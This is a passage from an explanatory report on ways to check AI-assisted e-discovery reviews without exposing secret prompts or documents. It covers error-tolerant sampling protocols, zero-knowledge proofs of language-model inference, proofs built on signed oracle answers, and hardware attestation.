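*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of a perfect boundary and combines the idea with continuous TAR. In each round, the software picks the 1,000 unread documents with the highest scores, and the company labels them. The neutral party finds the cut-off that best fits those labels. It sends the opponent everything above the cut-off, everything else the company marked responsive, and a random selection of the rest.

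The neutral is most likely to pick documents just below the cut-off, where a company could most easily pass off a responsive document as a near miss. The chance of picking a document falls in inverse proportion to its rank below the cut-off. Suppose there are 1,000 rejected documents and the cut-off fits the company's labels perfectly. With the settings Dong and colleagues used in their tests, the neutral always picks the first nine, and has about a 9% chance of picking the hundredth and a 1% chance of picking the last. The opponent sees about 52 of them. If ten of the labels fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, the formula raises the total to about 330, so messy data makes checking much more intrusive even if the company is honest.

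In the strict version, the neutral shows the opponent the whole batch if the opponent finds one hidden responsive document and the court confirms it. The tolerant version requires the company only to choose a good cut-off, not to label every document correctly. The neutral therefore releases the rest of the batch only if the checks find enough responsive documents to show that a different cut-off would have been better.

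Dong and colleagues tested both versions on 723,537 documents from the TREC 2009 Legal Track, a public research exercise in finding evidence. One request about a company's "prepay" transactions had 2,154 responsive documents, and another about certain accounting treatments had 8,734. They compared both versions with the simple but drastic safeguard of showing the opponent every document that people review during training.

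The strict version found just as many responsive documents as full disclosure and revealed up to 50% fewer non-responsive ones. The tolerant version revealed up to 75% fewer, while its recall was at most 10% lower.

These savings look less impressive when compared with ordinary practice, in which the opponent receives almost no irrelevant documents. In the prepay test, people reviewed up to 30,000 documents, and the tolerant version revealed about 20% of the non-responsive ones. At 30,000, that is more than 5,500 irrelevant documents, whereas Uber had to hand over 300.

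In return, the opponent should get much better protection against a dishonest company, but the tests did not measure this because they assumed the company was honest. The mathematical guarantees apply only to a single batch sorted by score, not to the whole process. For one batch with 100 responsive documents, if even the best cut-off would misplace ten, the strict version gives a 99% chance of finding at least 90 of the responsive documents, whatever the company does. But the company can still hide a few responsive documents with very low scores, because the neutral rarely checks that far down. One of these might be an email that refers to the price rise only as "Project Maple".

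### Using a language model instead

The critical points protocol works because a straight boundary can divide the documents in only a limited number of ways. In the ten-document example, once the opponent has confirmed that number 6 is not responsive, no cut-off could make number 3 responsive. A language model following a prompt has no such limit, because a prompt can single out one email by its sender and date. Number 3 could then be responsive even if 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 were not. The same is true of every other document the company rejected, so all six would be critical points and the opponent would see all ten documents.

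Bhandari and Shan give a general measure of this problem, the *Leave-One-Out dimension*, which is the size of the largest group of documents in which any one could be the only responsive document under some possible rule. For a cut-off on a single score, it is at most two. If the possible rules include every prompt that someone could write, it could be as large as the collection, which for the manufacturer is 200,000 documents. If the company labels honestly, their protocol never shows the opponent more non-responsive documents than the Leave-One-Out dimension. In the worst case, no protocol that guarantees the opponent every responsive document can lower that limit by more than one document.

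This version works for any type of classifier, but the neutral party needs a way to test whether some classifier of that type fits a given set of labels. Standard software can do this for classifiers with straight boundaries. For a classifier defined by a prompt, the test would mean searching through every possible prompt, which nobody can do.

The neutral party could leave the prompt out of the calculation and fit a linear classifier to the model's decisions. Dong and colleagues suggest that language models could turn documents into more informative points, but did not test this. The protocol would still need to tolerate errors, and the opponent would see more irrelevant documents wherever the model's decisions did not follow a straight boundary.

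Using the language model's own relevance scores would be simpler but much easier to abuse. In the 2024 protocol, the neutral calculates the scores from labels that the opponent has had a chance to check. If the scores came from the manufacturer's secret prompt instead, the manufacturer could tell the model to treat anything about the March dinner as irrelevant. Those emails would get the lowest scores, and the neutral would almost never check them.

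A language model could also let the opponent give the neutral its own classifier. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan considered this but rejected it because the opponent would need the company's documents to build one. With a language model, the customers would only have to write a prompt. The neutral could run it on the 200,000 documents and look at those that the customers' prompt accepts and the manufacturer's model rejected. Bhandari and Shan warn that an opponent could design a classifier to extract sensitive information, so the neutral would have to read the customers' prompt before running it and send a sample of the disputed documents to the judge, not to the customers. Neither side would have to show its prompt to the other.

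No court appears to have used the critical points protocol or its error-tolerant version. A company would have little reason to volunteer for a procedure that can release a whole batch of documents after one mistake, and a judge might have to rule on many documents one by one. The calculations are also slow. Dong and colleagues developed a faster method, but the original protocol was still too slow for the TREC data, so they tested it on simulated points.

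A court could use the central idea at much lower cost. It could order the manufacturer to produce 100 documents from just below the model's cut-off, in addition to 300 rejected documents chosen at random. The extra 100 would test the borderline decisions, while the random sample might still catch a document that the prompt had pushed to the bottom of the ranking.

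## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed AI process was run

A neutral expert who runs the manufacturer's prompt has to see both the prompt and the documents. With a zero-knowledge proof, the manufacturer could run the prompt itself and convince the customers that it used the wording it committed to in March. For years these proofs were far too slow for large language models, but they became much faster in 2026. No litigant appears to have used one for document review yet.

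### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof needs an exact statement, and the manufacturer's might be, "We know a prompt that matches the March code, and when this model is given that prompt followed by document 17, it outputs 'responsive'."

*Completeness* means that if an honest company follows the procedure to prove a true statement, the customers' software accepts the proof. *Soundness* means that a dishonest company has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a design for proving runs of language models layer by layer, puts that chance at about 3 in 10³⁷ for a model with 32 layers. *Zero knowledge* means that the customers learn nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

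The company has to prove that it knows a prompt matching the hash code, not just that one exists. Many different texts almost certainly share any given hash code, even though nobody can find them, so proving that a match exists would mean little. The proof therefore needs *knowledge soundness*, a stronger property than ordinary soundness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) similarly requires it because an AI provider using that system claims to hold a full record of its calculations.

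To show that a proof is zero-knowledge, cryptographers have to show that the customers can't learn anything about the secret prompt from it. They do this by describing a *simulator*, a program that writes convincing records of the proof without knowing the prompt. Suppose the company seals some numbers, the customers ask a random question about them, and the company opens only the numbers that answer it. The simulator can fake a record of this exchange by choosing the question first and then preparing numbers to fit. If nobody can tell its records from real ones, the customers can't learn anything about the prompt from a real record, because they could have written one themselves. A cheating company can't use the same trick, because it has to seal its numbers before it knows the question.

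The company usually computes each question itself by hashing everything it has sealed so far. If it changes the sealed numbers to suit a question, the hash produces a different question. This method, the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

The proof reveals the statement being proved. Song lists what the simulator for a commercial AI service may receive, including the customer's request, the visible reply, the number of hidden reasoning tokens and upper limits on the system's size. For the manufacturer, the equivalent list would probably include the number of documents, the maximum length of the prompt and the model's decision on each document. Song also notes that a company can leak information by failing to produce a proof, if the failure depends on the hidden values.

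### Proving one run of a model

To prove what the model output for one email, the manufacturer first commits to the prompt, the email and the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that the developer set during training. It has to commit to the weights only once. Anthropic and its academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype for such proofs, in November 2026. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, and that this commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

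The customers also need to know which model's weights the code represents. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for models with public weights, lets anyone recompute the code from the published model. If the weights are secret, the customers may only be able to tell that the company used the same model every time.

The company then writes the run as equations. A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the numbers through a series of layers that mostly multiply them by weights and add the results. If the inputs 3 and 5 have the weights 2 and 4, the equation is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The equations have to cover every intermediate result as well as the final answer.

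These equations use whole numbers that wrap around to zero at a large prime, like hours on a clock. In Sable, the prime is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion. A cheater could exploit the wraparound, because the equations treat 26 and 26 plus the prime as the same number. Sable therefore limits the size of every value so that no total can pass the prime unnoticed.

If the customers checked every equation, they would do as much work as the model. Many systems avoid this with the *sumcheck protocol*, which reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a claim about a single value. Take four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, which the company says add up to 17. It has committed to the formula

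g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

which gives the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The two sides then proceed as follows:

1. The company adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The customers put in 0 and 1, get 8 and 9, and check that these add up to 17.
2. The customers choose a random value for x, say 10. Since 8 + 10 = 18, the company must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 18.
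3. The company sends g(10, y), which is −7 + 32y. The customers put in 0 and 1, get −7 and 25, and check that these add up to 18.
4. The customers choose a random value for y, say 4, which gives 121. The company uses its commitment to prove that g(10, 4) really is 121.

If the company had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the company would have to defend another false claim in the next step unless the customers happened to choose the crossing point. Sable picks its random values in this part of the proof from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so that is very unlikely.

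Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The customers do very little work, but the company has to go through all the remaining terms in every round.

In this example, the customers also learned from 8 + x that the first two secret numbers add up to 8 and the other two to 9. A zero-knowledge version hides such messages with random masks. Solberg has not built these masks for Sable, so its proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge.

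Finally, the company links the layers. In NanoZK, it makes separate proofs for each layer and commits to the values that pass from one layer to the next. The code for one layer's output must match the code for the next layer's input, so the company cannot swap the values in between. NanoZK's proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. A FlashProve proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

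The customers' expert would also have to trust the checking software. FlashProve includes proofs of the system's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also includes a slow verifier, written in Lean, that accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. However, Pogorelec notes that FlashProve comes with no guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so an expert would still need to compare them.

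### Why softmax is expensive and rounding matters

Some steps in a language model don't reduce neatly to multiplication and addition. When the model processes a token, its *attention* mechanism gives each earlier token a score, *s*, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. It does this with the *softmax* function:

share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get shares of about 73% and 27%. Most systems store the exponentials in a table beforehand to avoid calculating them inside the proof. The company then proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. In Sable's table, the highest score becomes 1,024, a score one point lower becomes 377, and any score more than about 7.6 points below the highest becomes zero.

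One lookup takes little compute, but attention compares every token with all the tokens before it. Qwen2.5-32B, the main model in Solberg's tests, does this in 40 parallel "heads" in each of its 64 layers. A text of 4,096 tokens therefore needs about 21 billion exponentials, one per comparison. Counting its other table lookups and range checks, Sable makes 108 billion lookups for a text of this length, and 720 billion for one four times as long.

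Another problem is that rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same input. AI chips normally use floating-point numbers and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The difference is usually harmless, but when two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model chooses next, and then everything after it. A proof of an exact calculation needs one correct answer, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

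The whole-number version of a model behaves a little differently from the original. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Solberg also reports that FlashProve's version chose a different token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

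The manufacturer would therefore have to use the whole-number version for the actual review. If it ran the ordinary model in March and generated the proof with the whole-number version in September, the two might classify borderline documents differently even if nobody had cheated. The manufacturer should also measure recall on the whole-number version's decisions, since those determine what the customers receive.

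FlashProve-Next proves that an ordinary floating-point run stayed within a known margin of rounding error, so the floating-point arithmetic doesn't have to be replaced. In tests on five models, Song found no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of the main matrix calculations.

### Proving a whole document review

For the full review, the company publishes one code for the model's weights, *W*, one for the prompt, *p*, and one for the numbered list of documents, *d₁* to *d₂₀₀,₀₀₀*. It also publishes the model's calls, *y₁* to *y₂₀₀,₀₀₀*. It then proves that, for every *i* from 1 to 200,000:

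yᵢ = F(W, p, dᵢ)

*F* is the exact whole-number calculation. The prompt and the documents stay secret, but every proof must use the same three codes, so the company can't use a narrower prompt for awkward emails, skip a document or change a decision afterwards. When it hands over the responsive documents, the customers can check each one against the committed list and see whether any are missing.

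The proof can cover privileged documents because nobody has to read them. The customers would learn how many of these documents the model marked responsive, but not whether the company was right to call them privileged.

Existing systems do not fully fit this task. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) focuses on users who want to know which model answered them, and the main secret is the provider's weights. The manufacturer, by contrast, could use a public model but must hide its prompt and documents. Sable's verifier needs to see the full text that the model reads. NanoZK can hide the input from an auditor, but Wang tested complete layers only at a much smaller size than GPT-2, a language model from 2019. FlashProve-Next is designed to hide a provider's prompts, but Song has not finished the zero-knowledge argument for its newest version.

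The company also can't make the proof alone if it uses a commercial model whose weights it doesn't have. The model's provider would have to make the proof, keep a record of the review, and do a lot of extra computing.

Even a perfect proof would not show that the list of documents was complete or that the prompt was fair. The model might also misunderstand a fair prompt, and the proof would still be valid even though the answer was wrong. Whether a document is responsive depends on human judgment, so the customers would still need a random sample to estimate recall.

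### Testing a secret prompt in public

The customers could learn more about whether the prompt is fair without reading it. Once the company has committed to the prompt, the customers could write 50 test emails, some clearly responsive and some clearly not. The company would then prove what the model outputs when given the secret prompt followed by each email. If the model rejected every email about early discussions with distributors, the customers could take the results to the judge.

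The customers must keep the test emails secret until the company has committed to its prompt, or the lawyers could write the prompt to pass the test. Even then, a dishonest company might tell the model to be generous with any email that lacks the company's usual footer. The customers could make this trick harder by changing one or two details in emails they have received. But if they have never heard of "Project Maple", they won't think to include it in a test.

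The test also poses a risk to the company. Fifty yes-or-no answers convey at most 50 bits of information, but the answer for a test email about a dinner in March could reveal whether the lawyers care about that dinner. To limit this risk, a judge could approve the test emails first.

If the lawyers had split the prompt into public definitions and secret guidance, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the model received both parts. As another test, the company could run the model with the definitions alone and prove how many documents changed from responsive to non-responsive when it added the guidance. If the number were zero, the customers would know that the guidance had not removed any documents. If it were 3,000, they would have a good reason to ask the judge to read the guidance. This would roughly double the cost, but it would address the customers' main worry about a divided prompt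 while revealing only one number.

A regulator could use the same approach to test a company's secret model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes zkLLMPoT, which lets a company prove that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. On one Nvidia A100 chip, the proof for a 512-token input took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Those times cover only the operations included in the proof. The auditor needed less than half a second to check the proof.

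A company could score well in an audit with one model and then give its customers a different one. To rule this out, the regulator could require proofs for a random selection of real requests, using the same code for the weights as in the audit.

### What a proof costs

Xia and colleagues describe several reasons why proving a run takes much longer than running the model. AI chips are designed for low-precision arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The company must also commit to the intermediate values, which can outnumber the weights. For a text of 4,096 tokens, Sable commits to roughly 80 billion values besides the weights of its 32-billion-parameter model. These values may not fit in the chip's memory, in which case the system has to move data in and out or recalculate it.

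The table compares three systems on a single chip, though they do not prove exactly the same thing. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a text, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply.

| System | Model | Tokens | Chip | Time to prove | Proof size | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 seconds | Under 200 kB | Yes |
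| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 | H100 | 59 seconds alone, or about 9 each in a batch of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 seconds | 345.7 MiB | No |

The zkLLM figures come from Xia and colleagues. The 59-second figure for a single FlashProve request comes from *Maverick* (2026), which describes a competing method and shares its name with Meta's model. FlashProve is fast for a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick partly because the model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

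Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model, and about 90 times as long as running an ordinary, optimized version. FlashProve needs about 72 times the normal chip time on average and 94 times under the heaviest load. That is still a big improvement on the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

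Waiting a minute for each proof would be too slow for a chatbot user but acceptable in a document review, which already takes weeks. Part of the proving work concerns the model's fixed weights, so proving several documents together costs less per document. If the manufacturer's prompt and an average document total 4,096 tokens, Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four documents together, at 4.4 cents each. At that rate, all 200,000 documents would take 146 days on one chip, or about five days on 30 chips. They would cost about $8,800, compared with roughly $13,000 to have people read the model protocol's sample.

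Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a large lawsuit. The estimate assumes that a zero-knowledge version would cost about the same as Sable. FlashProve's speed suggests this is realistic, but its published tests stop at 1,024 tokens, and a prompt of several pages would use most or all of that. The proofs would also fill more than 11 terabytes, and checking them would take one processor core about 16 days.

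### Checking only part of the calculation

Some researchers reduce the computation required by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to all the model's intermediate values, and the verifier checks one or more random paths through them. The verifier picks a value in the output, checks that it follows from the values that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input. Checking isolated values did not work well, because the differences between two models tended to appear only in the later layers.

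The company can produce this kind of proof in milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method caught every attempt to substitute a very different model, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values also failed. But the mathematical guarantee applies only when the substituted model behaves substantially differently from the right one. The manufacturer would be more tempted to run the right model and change its decisions on a few emails.

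The method also reveals too much. The company has to open the chosen values, the values that feed into them and the weights that connect them. Near the start of the model, those values come directly from the text, so opening them would expose at least part of a secret prompt. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not zero-knowledge and discuss ways to make it so.

FlashProve-Next keeps the values hidden but still checks only a random selection of the calculations. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is:

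(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ at one half and 105 checks, a cheating company's chance of success is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ per attempt. Song uses so many checks because the company chooses them by hashing its own data and could keep retrying until it got a convenient selection. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be only about one in two trillion. FlashProve-Next makes 105 checks in each of three groups, or 315 in total. If an outsider supplies the random numbers, FlashProve-Next uses 153 checks but accepts a higher chance of error.

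By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the calculation, or half of the generated tokens, is wrong. Song chose this threshold to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, which would make most of the calculation wrong. The threshold is poorly suited to a lawsuit because, if the model writes a 100-word explanation along with its call, the company could change only the call. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 checks and make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and a single changed word could still fall below it.

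The manufacturer would do better to prove complete runs for a random sample of documents. Once it had committed to all its calls, the customers could choose 300 documents. At Sable's speed, the proofs would take about five hours on one chip and cost about $13. With a sample of this size, the customers would probably catch the manufacturer if it had changed 1% of the calls, but probably not if it had changed only the calls on 20 emails about the March dinner. To be sure of catching that, they would need proofs for all 200,000 documents.

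## When the standard depends on human judgment

Even valid proofs for all 200,000 documents couldn't show that the model's decisions were right, because no equation defines "responsive" and somebody has to read an email to judge whether it qualifies. Standards such as "reasonable" and "fit for duty" also require human judgment. Similarly, a drug company can often learn whether a molecule is toxic only by testing it.

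In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that some such claims can't be demonstrated in zero knowledge, even if the verifier can spend far longer on the check than the original task took.

In one of their examples, an AI system uses an employee's medical records to draft an assessment of whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that the conclusion is sound, but checking it requires a physician's judgment about records that the employee wants to keep private. In another example, a company wants to convince a business partner that a molecule designed by AI has certain properties. The partner would need a sample to run its own tests, but could also analyze it to discover the molecule's secret structure.

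Chiesa and colleagues treat the physician or the laboratory as an *oracle*, something that answers questions but whose inner workings the proof can't use. The prover's claim then has this form:

There is a secret *w* such that Dᶠ(x, w) = 1

Here *x* is the public conclusion, *f* is the oracle, and *D* is a procedure that queries the oracle and outputs 1 if the answers support the conclusion.

### Why the verifier has to ask about the secret

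Their argument uses an imaginary table in which each row is a possible secret, such as a molecule, and each column is a test. The prover claims that at least one row passes every test, and wants to hide which one. The results are random, so the results for one molecule give no clue about any other. A small version might look like this:

| Molecule | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
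| 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 6 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 7 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 8 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

No molecule here passes all three tests, so the claim is false. A verifier could discover this by checking all eight rows, but the number of rows doubles with every extra test. With 100 tests there are about 10³⁰ molecules, and nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of them. The chance that none of them passes every test is about 37%.

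Suppose there were a zero-knowledge proof for this kind of claim. A cheating prover could pick a molecule at random, say number 5, and run the honest prover's software with an input stating that number 5 passed Test 1. The software would send exactly the messages it would send if number 5 had passed everything.

The verifier can ask the laboratory for the real results, but these differ from the cheater's version only in row 5. If the verifier never asks about that row, it sees the same thing whether the prover is cheating or honest, so it must either accept the cheater or reject an honest prover whose molecule passed.

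A reliable verifier must therefore nearly always ask about the secret row when the prover is honest. It can do that only if it knows which molecule to name, so the honest prover's messages must have revealed the secret.

Chiesa and colleagues also considered a requirement weaker than perfect secrecy, under which the verifier may learn something about the secret but not enough to recover it or to find another one that would pass. That requirement is impossible to meet too, because anyone who has the verifier's list of questions can test each molecule against it until they find the secret.

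Adding an opponent doesn't help either. In *debate*, a proposed method for checking AI systems, a second AI system challenges the prover's claim in front of the verifier. An opponent that has the secret can leak it. If the opponent doesn't have the secret, the verifier could make the challenges itself, and the same argument applies.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out any method that works for every claim of this kind. A particular claim about medical records or emails may still be provable, because real judgments are not random. A physician who passes one employee will probably pass another with nearly identical records. The critical points protocol relies on such a pattern. If a straight boundary separates the responsive documents from the rest, the neutral party can use the confirmed labels to rule out other documents without showing them to the opponent.

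Parts of a judgment may also follow a fixed rule. If a request covers only emails sent before a certain date, the manufacturer can write the date check as an equation and prove it in the ordinary way.

The manufacturer's recall claim is quite different from the theorem's, since nobody is searching for a single email that passes 100 random tests, but the practical obstacle is similar. The customers can't check a label unless somebody reads the email, and they can't read it themselves without learning what it contains.

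### Getting the answers signed

Chiesa and colleagues avoid the problem by having the oracle sign its answers. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone can check with a matching public key. The laboratory would sign each question together with its answer. For example, it might sign a statement that a certain molecule passed Test 1.

The partner could check the signed results without contacting the laboratory, but seeing them would identify the molecule. The company therefore keeps the results secret and proves in zero knowledge that it has a set of results for a secret molecule, that every signature is valid, and that the results support the conclusion. Checking signatures is an ordinary calculation, so existing proof systems can handle it. To prove a false claim, the company would have to forge the laboratory's signature.

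This works for any procedure that relies on an oracle, if the oracle signs its answers and a secure hash function exists. The public claim must also identify what the results are about. For instance, the drug company could commit to the molecule's structure so it can't later offer its partner a different molecule.

The signer sees the secret because the questions contain it. The physician still reads the medical records, and the laboratory handles the molecule. Both sides have to trust the signer to give genuine answers and protect the signing key, and the prover also has to trust the signer to keep the questions private. If the laboratory signs a false result, the proof will still be valid, but its conclusion may be wrong.

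Sometimes a signature alone is enough. If the physician signs the statement "fit to work at heights", the employer can accept it like any other medical certificate. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the conclusion combines answers from several people, or when the signed answers contain details that the verifier must not see.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, independently developed another method that uses signed answers. Their goal was short proofs rather than secrecy. Anyone can check such a proof, even if the source of the answers is no longer available, and the prover can extend it as new answers arrive without reprocessing the old ones. Extending the proof this way would help a company that hands over documents in stages, though the company would need to add zero knowledge for secrecy.

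Digital identity cards already combine signatures with zero-knowledge proofs. A government signs a digital driving license, and the holder's phone proves that the license is valid and that the holder is old enough, without revealing anything else on it. Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat report in *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials* that Google Wallet uses their system to let people verify themselves to the dating app Bumble. *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025), a comparison of two such systems, reports that a Pixel 6 Pro phone takes 1.17 seconds to make a proof and 0.68 seconds to check one.

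### An illustration: signed labels for a document review

The manufacturer could use signed answers to prove its recall without showing the customers the sampled documents. The design below is an illustration, not an existing court procedure, and uses the model protocol's sample sizes of 400 accepted and 3,400 rejected documents.

1. The manufacturer numbers its 200,000 documents and sends the customers a salted hash of each one. It also tells them which numbers the model accepted.
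2. The customers supply a random starting number for a program that picks the 3,800 documents.
3. A neutral reviewer, whom both sides have approved, receives those documents in shuffled order and checks each one against its hash. The reviewer doesn't know what the model decided.
4. The reviewer labels every document, makes a salted hash of the full list of labels, and signs it. Both sides receive the signed hash, but only the manufacturer receives the list and the salt.
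5. The manufacturer proves in zero knowledge that it has a list matching the signed hash, that the list has a label for every document in the sample, and that the estimated recall is above 75%.

If the reviewer labelled *a* of the accepted documents and *b* of the rejected ones responsive, the last part of the proof is that:

50a / (50a + 52.9b) > 0.75

Each accepted document in the sample represents 50 in the collection (20,000 / 400), and each rejected one represents about 52.9 (180,000 / 3,400). With the earlier figures of 360 and 102, the estimate is 77% and the company passes. The list must be complete because the manufacturer could otherwise leave out labels that hurt it.

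The proof should take little computing time because it covers only the labels, since the reviewer has already checked the documents against their hashes. In Google's published benchmarks for the software behind its identity proofs, one laptop core takes about 0.24 seconds to prove knowledge of two kilobytes of hashed data. A list of 3,800 numbers and labels would take up about 15 kilobytes, so the hashing part of the proof might take two seconds. Reading the documents would be by far the largest expense, at about $13,000.

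Most of the privacy comes from the neutral reviewer rather than the cryptography. The customers never see the 3,298 irrelevant documents among the rejected ones, whereas in *FTC v. Uber* the opponent received all 300 sampled documents. A single trusted reviewer could more simply announce *a* and *b* after finishing the labels. The manufacturer would gain little by hiding those totals, since it now knows about the 102 responsive documents the model missed and would normally have to hand them over.

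The proof would be more valuable if the manufacturer didn't want any one outsider to see the whole sample. Ten reviewers could each label 380 documents and sign their own lists, and the manufacturer could prove the combined result. It could also link that proof to one showing that the committed prompt produced the model's decisions, so the customers would know both proofs concerned the same review.

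### Honest mistakes by the reviewer

The theory assumes that an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people sometimes give different answers. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that even the best human reviewers make mistakes.

Small error rates can seriously distort the result because the rejected sample contains so many irrelevant documents. If the reviewer got a random 5% of the labels wrong, about 165 irrelevant documents in the rejected sample would count as responsive documents that the model had missed. The estimated recall would fall from 77% to about 55%, and a company with an adequate review would fail the test.

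*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests asking several people and taking the majority answer. If three reviewers each made independent mistakes on 5% of the documents, the majority would be wrong on about 0.7%. That would raise the estimate to about 73%, which is still a fail. It would take less work to have a second person recheck the 260 or so rejected documents that the first reviewer had labelled responsive. This would bring the estimate back to about 77%, although the customers would also want some documents labelled irrelevant to be rechecked.

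### A biased reviewer

A reviewer who favors the manufacturer can do more damage than a careless one. Suppose an honest reviewer would have found 150 responsive documents in the rejected sample, for an estimated recall of 69%. A biased reviewer could turn this failing result into a pass by changing 37 of the 3,800 labels, or about 1%. The customers would receive a valid proof and have no documents to check it against.

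Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can rely on spot checks if the result is *robust*, meaning that only a substantial share of wrong answers would change it. Somebody would have to reread about 300 randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 37 false labels. The closer the true recall is to 75%, the fewer labels the reviewer needs to change and the more documents somebody has to reread.

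The customers can't do the rereading without seeing the documents. Chiesa and colleagues point out that robustness reduces the number of questions a verifier has to ask, but each question can still reveal the secret. So a judge or a second neutral would have to do the rereading. Neither the first reviewer nor the manufacturer should know in advance which documents that person will choose.

Each side could instead nominate a reviewer. Both reviewers would label the whole sample, and the judge would decide the documents they disagreed on. This would double the amount of reading, but the customers would no longer depend on one person's honesty.

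### A disputed reading of the request

An honest and careful reviewer can still apply the wrong definition. If the reviewer adopts the manufacturer's narrow reading of the request, the company could prove a recall of 77% even though recall would be 54% under the customers' reading.

The two sides should therefore agree on written labelling instructions before the reviewer starts, and the reviewer should include a hash of them in the signed list. Goldwasser and Kalai similarly suggest that when a database changes over time, the question should include the version number, so that the signature shows which version the answer came from.

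If the parties can't agree on a definition, the reviewer could label each document twice, once under each side's definition. The manufacturer would then try to prove that its recall exceeds 75% under both. If it succeeds, it passes whichever definition is right. If it succeeds only under its own definition, the judge has to decide what the request means, but can do so without reading the prompt.

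The parties also need to name the reviewer beforehand. Otherwise the manufacturer could secretly hire five reviewers and use the most favorable list, and checking the signatures wouldn't reveal this because they would all be genuine.

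## Hardware attestation of an AI run

A processor can also sign statements about the software it is running, but not about whether an email is responsive. If the manufacturer ran its review in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor, the customers could check which program made the decisions without seeing the prompt. This should take much less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but the customers would have to trust the company that made the chip.

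### How remote attestation works

The processor encrypts the memory of the protected area, so that even someone who controls the machine's operating system can't read it. The customers can't inspect the machine, though, so they need evidence that the right program is running in a genuine protected area. *Remote attestation* is a way to get that evidence from a distance. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out the checks involved. In the manufacturer's case, the procedure might have five steps:

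1. The two sides agree on a review program. The customers' expert reads the code and calculates its hash, which becomes the approved value.
2. The manufacturer starts the program in the protected area. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and this hash is called the *measurement*.
3. The customers send a *nonce*, a random number that they have never used before.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key built into its hardware. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
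5. The customers check the certificate and the signature, compare the measurement with the approved value, and make sure that the nonce is theirs.

If someone had added a line telling the program to skip the chief executive's emails, the measurement would not match. The nonce stops the company from running the approved program once, saving the signed statement, and sending it again while running a different program.

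The program also creates a new pair of keys when it starts, and the processor includes the public key in its signed statement. Anyone can then use that key to encrypt data that only the program can decrypt. Google Cloud supplies software that sets up an encrypted channel this way, so an app can make sure it sends prompts only to a server that has passed the attestation checks.

### What goes in and what comes out

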